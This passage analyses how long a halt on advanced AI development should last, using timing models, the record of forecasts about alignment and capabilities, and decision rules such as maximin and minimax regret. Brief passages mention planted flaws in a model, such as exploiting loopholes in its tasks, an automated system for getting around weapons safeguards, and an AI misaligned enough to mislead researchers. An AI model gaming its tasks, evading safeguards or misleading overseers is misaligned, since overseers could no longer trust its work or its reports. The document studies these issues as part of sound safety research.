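Several readers thought the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary. One argued that a million or a billion years would have been just as defensible and would have made the model favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agrees that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, but answers that the later models, which include discounting and risk aversion, don't give that result.

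In the simpler timing model, too, the best delay hardly depends on how long people could live. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the lifespan from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. The change is small because the best delay depends on the fraction of the gain that people lose by dying before they can receive it, and that fraction hardly changes once the gain is large.

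A much smaller prize does change the answer. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the same formula gives these delays for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly cut in risk | 1,400 years after launch | 60 years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | 74 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.4 years |

At a 10% rate of progress, someone who expects better treatments but no cure for ageing should therefore want a halt about twice as long. The 74-year delay in the top row is based on the assumption that people would value the 60 years equally whenever they began, but few people now alive would see the end of that wait.

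The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter pointed out that the rich or the citizens of a few countries might keep the treatments for themselves. If only a tenth of people benefited, the average gain would be a tenth as large. If those people had a lifespan of 1,400 years, the average lifespan would still be 176 years, which is enough to keep the recommended delay fairly short. But the average would hide that nine in ten people had taken the risk and gained nothing.

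Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom includes a case in which the death rate falls to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. With AGI available from the start and a 50% risk, the recommended pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 15 years at a lower discount rate. Critics wanted the main calculation to include the probability of such a breakthrough, but Bostrom doesn't estimate it.

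The models assume that a failed launch can lead to nothing worse than death. A commenter warned that a near miss at alignment might be worse than extinction, for instance if a few powerful people used obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures are worse than death, each percentage point of risk removed is worth more, so on either view the halt should last longer to reduce the risk further before development resumes.

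### Would the date keep receding?

A reader of the paper worried that the calculation could postpone the end date forever. If the model gives a three-year wait this year, the reader argued, it will give another three years when someone runs it again next year, because it will count a new population with 40 years left to live.

The rule doesn't have this problem, because it sets a level of risk at which to resume, and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that level. If k is 10%, m is 2.5% and the risk has fallen from 50% to 30% after five years, rerunning the formula gives about four more years, for the same total of nine. The date moves later only if the risk doesn't fall as expected, or if people change k, m or their view of whose interests count.

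People might still put it off. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. Many people dislike an immediate danger far more than the same danger a year away, so delaying again can seem right every time the date arrives. Repeated delay could also happen without any inconsistency if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to leave the gamble for later. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about an international body with wide discretion over timing.

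### Earlier models with different inputs

In an economic model that Bostrom summarises, Jones (2024) calculates how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The risk comes from continued use rather than a single launch, and waiting does not reduce it. The best running time depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the total risk worth accepting rises greatly. Both Jones's and Bostrom's results imply that longer lives justify far larger risks than higher incomes do.

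McAleese (2022) compares the existential risk from AI with the total of the other existential risks that superintelligence might remove. Delay tends to reduce overall risk when AI accounts for a large share of it, and to increase overall risk when other dangers dominate. This is the basic rule's trade-off between k × r and m, viewed from an impersonal perspective. A planner using the estimates in GiveWell's model, with 5 points of risk from AI and 14 from everything else, would be much more wary of delay than one using the higher estimates of AI risk common today.

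### What changes the date most

Disagreement about the starting risk has a limited effect on the halt's length unless progress is slow. Doubling p0 lengthens a halt that is already worthwhile by ln(2)/k, which is about seven years if k is 10% and just over two if k is 30%. But the starting risk can still affect whether any halt is worthwhile. If k is 10%, a starting risk of 5% justifies no halt when the background hazard is 2.5%, but a 16-year halt when the hazard is 0.1%.

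The other two inputs matter more. At a hazard of 0.1%, changing k from 2% to 30% moves the end date by a century. At a k of 10%, changing the hazard from 2.5% to 0.1% moves it by 30 years, and that change comes almost entirely from counting future generations. How fast alignment research reduces the risk is a factual question, though nobody has measured it, but research during the halt will not settle whose interests count, because that depends on values.

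The formula can also be used backwards, to find which rates of progress would make a proposed date the best choice. Suppose someone counts only existing people, puts the starting risk at 20% and wants a two-year halt. With m at 2.5%, two years is the best length if research cuts the risk by about two-thirds each year, leaving 2% on the end date, but also if research cuts it by only 13% a year, leaving 15%. Two people could therefore vote for the same date even if one expects alignment to go very well and the other expects it to go badly.

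Amodei's hope that a year or two would make a great difference fits the faster rate. The twenty years in *A Narrow Path* would be about right on the impersonal view if the starting risk is 50%, the background hazard is 0.1% and each year of research removes around a fifth of the remaining risk. Neither proposal derives its figure this way, but it is reasonable to ask anyone defending a date which rate of progress would make it right.

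## Checking the record of forecasts about alignment

Anyone who defends an end date by naming a rate of alignment progress is making a forecast, and people have made such forecasts for years. A government that knew how accurate those forecasts had been could decide how far to trust the next one. But very few have reached their target dates, and fewer still named a result that an outsider could check. Therefore, most of the evidence about how wrong an end date might be comes from related subjects, such as AI capabilities, mathematics and large projects.

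### What a forecast would have to predict

To measure k, researchers would have to measure the risk of resuming development twice, at least a year apart, but nobody knows how to measure that risk. If k is 10% and the risk starts at 50%, a year of research lowers the risk by about five percentage points. Published estimates of the risk differ by 45 points or more, so researchers could not detect such a small change from them.

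Forecasters need an outcome they can look up later, so they predict something easier to observe than the difficulty of alignment. One example is *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. The answer will be the share of those experts who think the alignment techniques of the time are sufficient. This measures opinion, and experts could accept a method that later fails or spend years doubting one that works.

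A test with a known answer is better. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers could repeat this every year and plot the share of planted flaws they find. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own, which nobody can count.

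Simple counts of progress have a similar problem. By April 2025, Anthropic had identified over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, up from almost none a few years earlier. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion, so the company had found perhaps 3%. For safety, it matters much more whether that 3% includes the concepts involved in deception than whether it grows to 6% the next year.

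Success on existing models may also not carry over to stronger ones. Another forecasting question, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, quotes the company's warning that "the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic scenarios" until very powerful AI exists. If so, someone who predicted steady progress could be right every year and still be wrong about the systems that matter most.

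### Dated goals and what became of them

AI companies have published a few alignment goals with target dates. The most ambitious is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a new team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence in four years. Amodei's essay contains a company goal and a personal bet about interpretability. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives shorter-term safety goals, with the company's own account of how each one ended.

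| Goal | Set | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Anthropic: interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | 2027 | In regular use, but the share of problems it detects is unknown |
| Amodei: a reliable "MRI for AI" | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Too early to judge |
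| Anthropic: find ways around its safeguards as well as all its outside testers do | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Anthropic: plan a very secure research environment | April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September 2026, then broadly achieved |
| Anthropic: check systematically that training and behaviour match its published principles | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |

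OpenAI's four years have not quite run out. In June 2026, the 218 people forecasting Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* put the chance of success at 1%. The company had promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team of about 25 people never received anything close to that, according to half a dozen sources who knew its work. Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth year.

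This failure is therefore weak evidence about how hard alignment is. The team's leaders had based their forecast on resources that they never received. Anyone who sets an end date could make the same error, because a date that assumes a large research effort will be too early if companies work on other things during the halt. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI had also defined solving the problem to include convincing other researchers that it was solved, so even an excellent method might have missed the deadline.

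Amodei's goal for 2027 is a tool that catches most problems, while his separate bet on five to ten years is for a sophisticated and reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced AI. Anthropic (2026) reports that interpretability has become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent model reports include evidence from it. This is real progress, but it doesn't show whether the tools catch most problems.

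In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic had used to find its 30 million concepts. A much simpler method did better at recognising harmful requests, and the team moved most of its effort to other work. Earlier, in December 2020, MIRI had announced that the main research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed.

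Anthropic's 2026 goals are more useful for judging forecasts, because the company also published how confident it was. It had "moderate confidence" that it could build an automated system for finding ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping to make weapons. The system had to match everything that the hundreds of people in Anthropic's reward programme had found. It equalled or beat the best human entry on all eight test questions, for each of three versions of the safeguards. It took one or two days, while the humans took weeks or months, and Anthropic finished nearly three months early.

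The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of its model assessments that did not need interpretability, and moderate confidence in the rest of the goal. It checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with its principles, as planned, but found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Staff could not tell from this alone whether the data were fine or the check was too weak, and they stopped running it routinely. They also tested their arguments about alignment less thoroughly than intended. Anthropic then retired the goal to spend more time considering "which goals are most effective for alignment". The goal did not specify how well aligned the models had to be, so even full success would have meant only that the company had carried out certain checks.

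These are a company's verdicts on its own work, and there are only a handful. Still, they fit a pattern in which goals with a numerical test are met on time or early, while goals about alignment as a whole end in a discussion of what the goal should have been.

Outside forecasters seem to have become more pessimistic about alignment. In July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that 31% of the experts surveyed in 2029 would call alignment techniques sufficient. By June 2026, the forecast was 20%. Fewer than 40 people had answered, so a few new forecasters could have caused the drop, but it is not evidence that alignment is progressing faster than expected.

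### Forecasts of AI capabilities

Forecasts about capabilities are much easier to score than forecasts about alignment. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several standard tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% by June 2022. It scored 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025.

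Forecasters in a 2022 tournament made a similar error. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

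The large surveys of AI researchers have moved the same way. In 2022 respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. This means that a great deal surprised researchers in those twelve months, although it doesn't show that the 2022 forecast was wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society when the organisers of an expert panel repeated a question from summer 2025.

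Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress in competition mathematics, but at the same time they overestimated progress on a safety property: whether an image classifier still works after an attacker has subtly altered the picture. They expected a score of 70.4%, and the best system reached 66.6%. This test is closer to alignment than competition mathematics is, because it concerns whether a system behaves as intended under pressure. The result is thin evidence, since it comes from one test over one year.

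Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated capabilities. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Someone who looked back that year on forty years of AI forecasts would have learned to expect delays, and would have been badly wrong about the 2020s.

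### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts about famous mathematics problems are a harder test than forecasts about examinations, because nobody knows in advance that an answer is within reach. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of them or substantially help solve one. The median forecasts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

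Some forecasters had relied on statements by people close to the subject, and those statements conflicted. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said the company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps within a year and a half. That June the Clay Institute's president said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them.

On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the LEAP survey closed, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

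How wrong the experts were depends on the question's resolution rule, which counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Under this rule, a forecast of 20% by 2030 means a 20% chance that a proof appears by the end of 2028 and is accepted promptly. An expert who overlooked the rule and answered 10% for 2027 probably meant a 10% chance that a proof appears by then. On either reading, the typical expert thought what happened was unlikely but far from impossible.

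Events with a probability of 10% or 20% happen often, so this one surprise doesn't prove that the experts were biased. Together with the earlier surprises, it is stronger evidence of bias, although they are not independent, since the same rapid improvement in AI caused them all. When asked to imagine how the forecast might fail, Mayland had thought it more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.

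Other forecasts were no closer. In June 2026 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question requires the AI to work alone, and Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work, so the question may still be open. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asks whether AI will solve the next problem, whenever that happens. In November 2025 forecasters gave this a 38% chance.

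Knowing the state of the work did not help much either. In August 2026 Anthropic's staff asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It soon gave up and turned to a related problem about the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this to 67.2% after 650 failed ideas. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, called the result a genuinely interesting contribution, but he said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that there was "no pathway" from these methods to the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right about the methods, but a reader who concluded that a proof was years away would have been wrong within about three months.

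### Planned work that runs late

People who plan their own work tend to make the opposite error and underestimate how long it will take. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Planners imagine how the work should go and neglect how similar work went before. In a study published in 1994, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students estimated 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they estimated only 49 days on average.

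Daniel Kahneman, who helped name the planning fallacy, described a group in Israel that expected to finish writing a school curriculum in about two years. When Kahneman asked a colleague how long comparable groups had taken, the colleague realised that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The group carried on and took eight years, by which time the education ministry had lost interest.

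Large projects show the same tendency. In Bent Flyvbjerg's data on more than 16,000 of them, only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Some projects miss by far more than the average. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 computer projects and found a mean cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six cost about three times its budget and took almost 70% longer than planned. Adding a quarter to every cost estimate would therefore be about right on average, but some estimates would still be far too low.

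Anthropic's planned secure research environment is a small example. In early April 2026, the company set a mid-May goal for it, then moved the date to the end of September because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. This is a typical reason for delay, and the original estimate could hardly have included it.

A few projects finish early. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read human DNA in 15 years. It announced success in April 2003, two years ahead of schedule, largely because sequencing machines improved quickly. But it had defined success as sequencing about 92% of the genome. The rest was full of repeated sequences that the machines of the time could not put in order, and scientists did not finish it until 2022.

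### Which comparison fits alignment research

Adequate alignment may arrive sooner than most people expect if alignment research progresses as AI has recently, but it will arrive later than its planners say if the research is more like a large project. People have reasons for both views, and they disagree partly about how a halt would affect the research.

The case for expecting fast progress on alignment is that AI systems can do much of the research. OpenAI's plan in 2023 was to build an automated alignment researcher about as able as a human, then use huge amounts of computing power to run many copies. Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can surely contribute something to alignment. Mayland also points out that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines, and the reverse. That human researchers haven't solved alignment so far is therefore weak evidence about how long it would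 take with good AI systems, just as 167 years of failed attempts turned out to be weak evidence about the Riemann hypothesis.

A halt would remove part of this advantage. Forecasters underestimated AI in the 2020s because systems improved every year, and a halt is meant to stop that improvement. Researchers could still get better at using existing systems. For example, Claude's attempt failed in August, and the proof came in November. A halt that began in August would have prevented the proof if it required a stronger model, but not if Alpöge's guidance or a better approach made the difference. Whether the research keeps accelerating during a halt depends on whether better systems or better use of existing ones matters more for alignment.

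Proofs also have the advantage that a computer can check them. Nobody had to understand 17 million lines of Lean to know that they were correct, and an AI system can try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones without human help. By contrast, if an AI system proposes a way to align its successors, no program can check whether the method will work on a system nobody has built, and the system proposing it might be mistaken or misaligned itself. OpenAI recognised this problem, and its plan included deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the company's methods would expose them. Such tests are valuable, but unlike a proof, they don't cover every case.

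Some alignment work, such as finding planted flaws or ways around safeguards, has clear tests, and AI is already very fast at some of it. How much time AI saves overall depends on how much of the work is testable. Suppose alignment would take humans ten years, with eight spent on problems with clear tests and two on judging whether the results will hold for stronger systems. If AI does the testable part ten times faster but doesn't speed up the judging, the total falls to 2.8 years. If the testable part would take humans two years and the judging eight, the total falls only to 8.2 years. In the second case, an observer could watch AI solve one technical problem after another and wrongly conclude that alignment was almost solved.

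This may explain why Amodei hopes a year or two would bring great benefits, while Lifland, who also allows for help from AI, expects to need many more years. The record of capability forecasts supports Amodei's view on the parts with clear tests, but there is no good record for the rest.

The planning fallacy doesn't fit perfectly either. Alignment researchers don't know all the steps ahead of them, while railway builders know what a finished railway looks like and are familiar with most of the steps, so the researchers' estimates could be worse. They could also fail to finish, as two in five of the curriculum groups did. On the other hand, a discovery might make most of the planned steps unnecessary, which seldom happens in railway construction.

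### The size and direction of past errors

The cases with both a predicted and an actual duration give some idea of the scale.

| Forecast | Predicted time | Actual time | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad (superforecasters, 2022) | 13 years | 3 years | 0.2 |
| The same (AI specialists, 2022) | 8 years | 3 years | 0.4 |
| Human Genome Project | 15 years | 13 years | 0.9 |
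| Students' theses | 34 days | 56 days | 1.6 |
| A computer as chess champion (1958) | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Israeli school curriculum | 2 years | 8 years | 4 |
| Anthropic's secure environment, planning phase | 6 weeks | 26 weeks | 4 |

If errors in alignment forecasts are as large as these, research expected to take five years could take anywhere from one year to twenty. The true spread may be wider, because the table mostly lists well-known cases rather than a random sample and leaves out abandoned work, such as OpenAI's project or MIRI's 2017 programme.

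The direction of forecast errors is less certain than their size. Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly predicted progress too late, while people planning their own work have mostly expected to finish too early. Among the few alignment programmes with known results, none of the broad ones finished early, and several ended without reaching their goal. The lack of a clear test and the loss of better AI systems during a strict halt also make delay more likely. A government that imposes such a halt therefore has somewhat more reason to fear that alignment will take longer than forecast than to hope it will be quicker. But this conclusion rests on perhaps half a dozen programmes. Most had small teams, and one never received its promised computers. A well-funded effort with the AI systems of 2026 has no close precedent, and it could beat its forecasts by as much as the mathematicians'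 machines beat theirs.

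## Choosing a date when forecasts cannot be trusted

Forecasts of comparable work have been wrong by a factor of about four in both directions. Whether greater uncertainty favours a later end date depends on how much worse it is to end the halt too early than too late. A government could add years in case alignment takes longer than expected, but alignment might also take much less time, and then every added year would be wasted.

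### When more uncertainty means an earlier date

Suppose the number of years to adequate alignment follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 10. The logarithm of the number then follows a bell curve, so alignment is as likely to take more than 20 years as less than 5. If the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that alignment takes between 4 and 27 years. If the spread is 1.5, that range widens to between 2 and 45 years.

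Let F(T) be the chance that alignment is adequate by year T, and f(T) the probability density, which is roughly the chance that it becomes adequate during that year. Ending too early costs a lump sum L, and each year of overrun costs c. One more year of halt avoids the loss of L if alignment becomes adequate in that year, and costs c if it was adequate already. The best date is where the two balance:

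L × f(T) = c × F(T)

The ratio of L to c depends on whose interests count. Suppose that ending too early means a 50% chance of losing everything that safe AI would have saved, and that each year of overrun loses a fraction m of it. L/c is then 0.5/m, so ending too early is as bad as 20 years of overrun at the 2.5% hazard Bostrom uses for people alive today, and as bad as 500 years at the 0.1% hazard used earlier to illustrate the impersonal view.

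| Median years to adequate alignment | Spread | Best date if L equals 20 years of overrun | Best date if L equals 500 years of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Year 15 | Year 31 |
| 10 | 1 | Year 13 | Year 53 |
| 10 | 1.5 | Year 10 | Year 67 |
| 5 | 1 | Year 9 | Year 34 |
| 20 | 1 | Year 18 | Year 81 |
| 13.5 | 1.2 | Year 13 | Year 70 |

When the spread widens from 1 to 1.5, the date moves 14 years later in the last column but three years earlier in the one before it. A wider curve has less probability in the middle and more at both ends. Year 13 is near the middle, so the chance that alignment becomes adequate in that year falls from 3% to 2%. With L at 20, the expected gain from halting through that year drops from 0.6 years of overrun to 0.4, while the expected downside stays near 0.6, so the government should end the halt sooner. Year 53 is in the tail, where the chance rises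 from 0.19% to 0.27%. With L at 500, the gain increases from 0.9 to 1.4, so the halt should continue.

At the earlier date, year 10, there is still about an even chance that alignment is inadequate. The government accepts this risk because the remaining uncertainty stretches over so many decades that waiting a few more years would remove little of it. Even with L at 500, the best date gets later only until the spread reaches around 2.4, when it is about year 74, and then gets earlier as the spread widens further.

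Worse forecasts therefore widen the gap between the end date chosen by someone who counts only existing people and the one chosen by someone who also counts future generations. The gap is 40 years at a spread of 1 and 57 years at a spread of 1.5.

### Correcting a bias is different from admitting error

If past alignment forecasts had always been half the true time, a planner should double the next one. Doubling the median from 10 to 20 moves the date later in both columns of the table, and halving it moves the date earlier in both. A known bias therefore has a predictable effect on the date no matter whose interests count, but the possibility of error in either direction does not.

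In the seven earlier cases with both a predicted and an actual duration, the work took about 1.35 times as long as predicted (geometric mean), with a spread of about 1.2. A planner might trust a ten-year forecast to within a spread of 0.5. Adjusting that forecast to match those cases gives the bottom row of the table. If L equals 500 years of overrun, the adjustment moves the date from year 31 to year 70. If L equals 20, it moves the date from year 15 to year 13, because the wider spread pulls the date earlier by more than the correction for lateness pushes it back.

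Seven cases this varied are a poor basis for estimating either number, and the direction of the bias is especially uncertain. A planner should probably correct only modestly for lateness but widen the spread considerably.

Using the lognormal curve also means assuming that alignment eventually becomes adequate. Adding a 20% chance that it never does would not change the end date. That chance reduces f(T) and F(T) by the same proportion, so the benefit and harm of waiting another year still balance at the same point. The expected loss is higher, but no end date can avoid the increase.

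### Preparing for the worst case

All these calculations need a median and a spread, and a government may have no good reason to prefer any particular values. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) treats such deep uncertainty as normal in long-term policy, and counts disagreement about the value of the outcomes as part of it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in such conditions. Several rules for choosing a date need no probabilities.

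The simplest rule is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Under maximin, the best option is the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It seems like the natural rule for anyone afraid of catastrophe.

To apply maximin here, take the earlier formula for the chance of success, exp(−mt) × (1 − p0 × exp(−kt)), with a starting risk (p0) of 50%. Suppose research might cut the risk by 2%, 10% or 30% a year (k), and nobody can say which rate is most likely. For a halt of any length, the slowest progress gives the lowest chance of success, so maximin always gives the date that is best when k is 2%. By the earlier calculation, that means a halt of 118 years if the hazard (m) is 0.1% a year, and no halt if it is 2.5%.

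If research might make no progress, maximin rules out a halt on both views. Anderson and Zachary (2022) criticize maximin in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* because it can let a single disastrous scenario determine the decision, even when the choice hardly matters in that scenario. With a 0.1% annual hazard and no progress, a 50-year halt lowers the chance of success from 50% to 48%. If progress is 10% a year, the same halt raises it from 50% to 95%. A government following maximin would give up the 45-point gain to avoid the two-point loss.

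### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration. It holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Applied to AI, it supports starting a halt before anyone has proved that advanced systems are dangerous.

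Some versions go further and place the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a long moratorium with no set end date, which governments could lift once humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced development will not cause catastrophe. Low-risk uses of AI would continue, and more would be allowed as understanding improved.

The main objection to a strong precautionary principle, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that it forbids every option when there are risks on all sides. An AI halt is a clear example. Resuming might cause irreversible damage, but so might extending the halt, if it became permanent or if an engineered pandemic struck in the meantime. As Bostrom puts it, the choice is between "different risky trajectories", with no safe baseline.

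A defender of the precautionary principle can reply that extinction is so much worse than delay that precaution should apply to extinction first. This reply is strong on the impersonal view, but it depends on comparing the two harms, and the principle provides no way to do that. The principle also doesn't help decide whether the halt should last five years or fifty.

### Minimax regret

A date's regret is how much worse it turns out to be than the best date for the same facts. Under the minimax regret rule, the government chooses the date whose largest possible regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says the rule is appealing because maximum regret measures how far a choice could fall short of the best one, whatever the true state of the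 world.

Hopeless cases affect the decision less under minimax regret than under maximin, because when every date does about equally badly, no choice produces much regret. Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, and minimax regret had a slightly lower average cost, 0.329 against 0.343. They add that public bodies like minimax regret because it follows a clear procedure and so avoids any suggestion of favouritism. Britain's electricity grid operator has used it every year to decide which network projects to start.

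The next table shows the regrets for a halt, calculated with the same formula, starting risk and rates of progress as before. A regret of 0.10 means the chance of success is ten percentage points lower than with the best date.

| Hazard (m) | Length of halt | Regret if k = 2% | Regret if k = 10% | Regret if k = 30% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0 years | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
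| 2.5% | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.02** |
| 2.5% | 10 years | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2.5% | 20 years | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 20 years | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 50 years | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | **0.07** |
| 0.1% | 100 years | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For people alive today, five years is the best of these lengths. Whichever rate of progress turns out to be true, the government loses at most about two percentage points compared with the best halt for that rate. With a two-year halt, the upper end of the delay Amodei hopes for, it could lose 10 points. On the impersonal view, 50 years is slightly better than 100.

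If the government could pick any length, the answers would be about 5.3 years and 63 years. Only two of the three rates of progress affect each answer. At the higher hazard, a longer halt increases the regret for 2% progress and reduces the regret for 10% progress. The worst regret is smallest where the two are equal, so removing the 30% case would not change the answer. More generally, Anderson and Zachary prove that at most two scenarios determine the answer when a planner chooses a single number, such as a date, and each scenario's regret falls steadily to its lowest point and then rises.

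The most common objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the 0.1% hazard applies and a legislature has only two bills before it, one for a 50-year halt and one for a 100-year halt, and measures regret against the better of the two. The worst regret is then 0.067 for the 50-year bill and 0.046 for the 100-year bill, so a legislature using minimax regret would choose the 100-year bill.

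Now someone introduces a 20-year bill. Its worst regret is 0.19, so it can't win. But it would have been the best of the three if progress is 30% a year, and this raises the worst regret of the 100-year bill to 0.074. The 50-year bill now wins. A lobbyist who wanted 50 years could get this result by proposing a 20-year bill that nobody intends to pass. Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can be made to win by adding a suitably designed alternative.

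Governments can prevent this trick by measuring regret against every possible date, as the table does. Some theorists also regard the rule's sensitivity to the available dates as reasonable, since what a decision-maker has reason to regret depends on what the options were. The rule's sensitivity to the list of scenarios is harder to defend.

### Which cases to admit

The choice of three rates of progress is arbitrary, so the next table adds one more case at a time and shows which of the halt lengths already considered then has the smallest worst-case regret. It also includes the options of no halt and a permanent halt. For people alive today, a permanent halt is worth about 3% of a successful launch, since they would live 40 more years instead of 1,400. On the impersonal view, a future without advanced AI is assumed to be half as good as one with safe AI. This can hold only if the other dangers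 eventually subside.

| Case added to the list | Choice with m = 2.5% (existing people) | Choice with m = 0.1% (impersonal view) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 50 years |
| Research cuts the risk by only 1% a year | 5 years | 100 years |
| Research makes no progress, so the risk stays at 50% | 5 years | 50 years |
| Any halt, however short, becomes permanent | No halt | 50 years |
| Alignment never becomes adequate, and resuming always ends in catastrophe | 5 years | A permanent halt |

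The five-year halt still has the lowest worst-case regret after most of the additions. It no longer does when the list includes a halt that becomes permanent, because existing people would then lose almost everything they could have gained from resuming. That regret is 0.47, while the worst regret with no halt is still 0.29. The rule ignores how likely each case is, so a one-in-a-million chance of permanence would have the same effect as an even chance.

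On the impersonal view, the result depends on the case where alignment never becomes adequate. Bostrom accepts a similar case even when counting only existing people. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch. In the table's version of this case, a halt with any end date leads to catastrophe, so its regret is the 0.50 that a permanent halt would have saved. A permanent halt has a worst regret of 0.48, which occurs if progress would have been fast. The choice between a 50-year halt and a permanent one therefore depends on a difference of 0.02 in worst regret.

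Small changes to the assumptions reverse this result. If a future without advanced AI would be only 40% as good, the permanent halt's worst regret rises to 0.58 and a halt with an end date is again the better choice. But halts of 20, 50 and 100 years then tie at 0.40, so minimax regret doesn't help choose among them. If a future under a permanent halt would be worthless, the fear of entrenchment becomes decisive on the impersonal view too, and having no halt beats any halt by 0.48 to 0.50.

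People who disagree about the end date could thus continue their argument over which cases are plausible enough to include. Anderson and Zachary point out that a planner who adopts any minimax rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities often ends up depending on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

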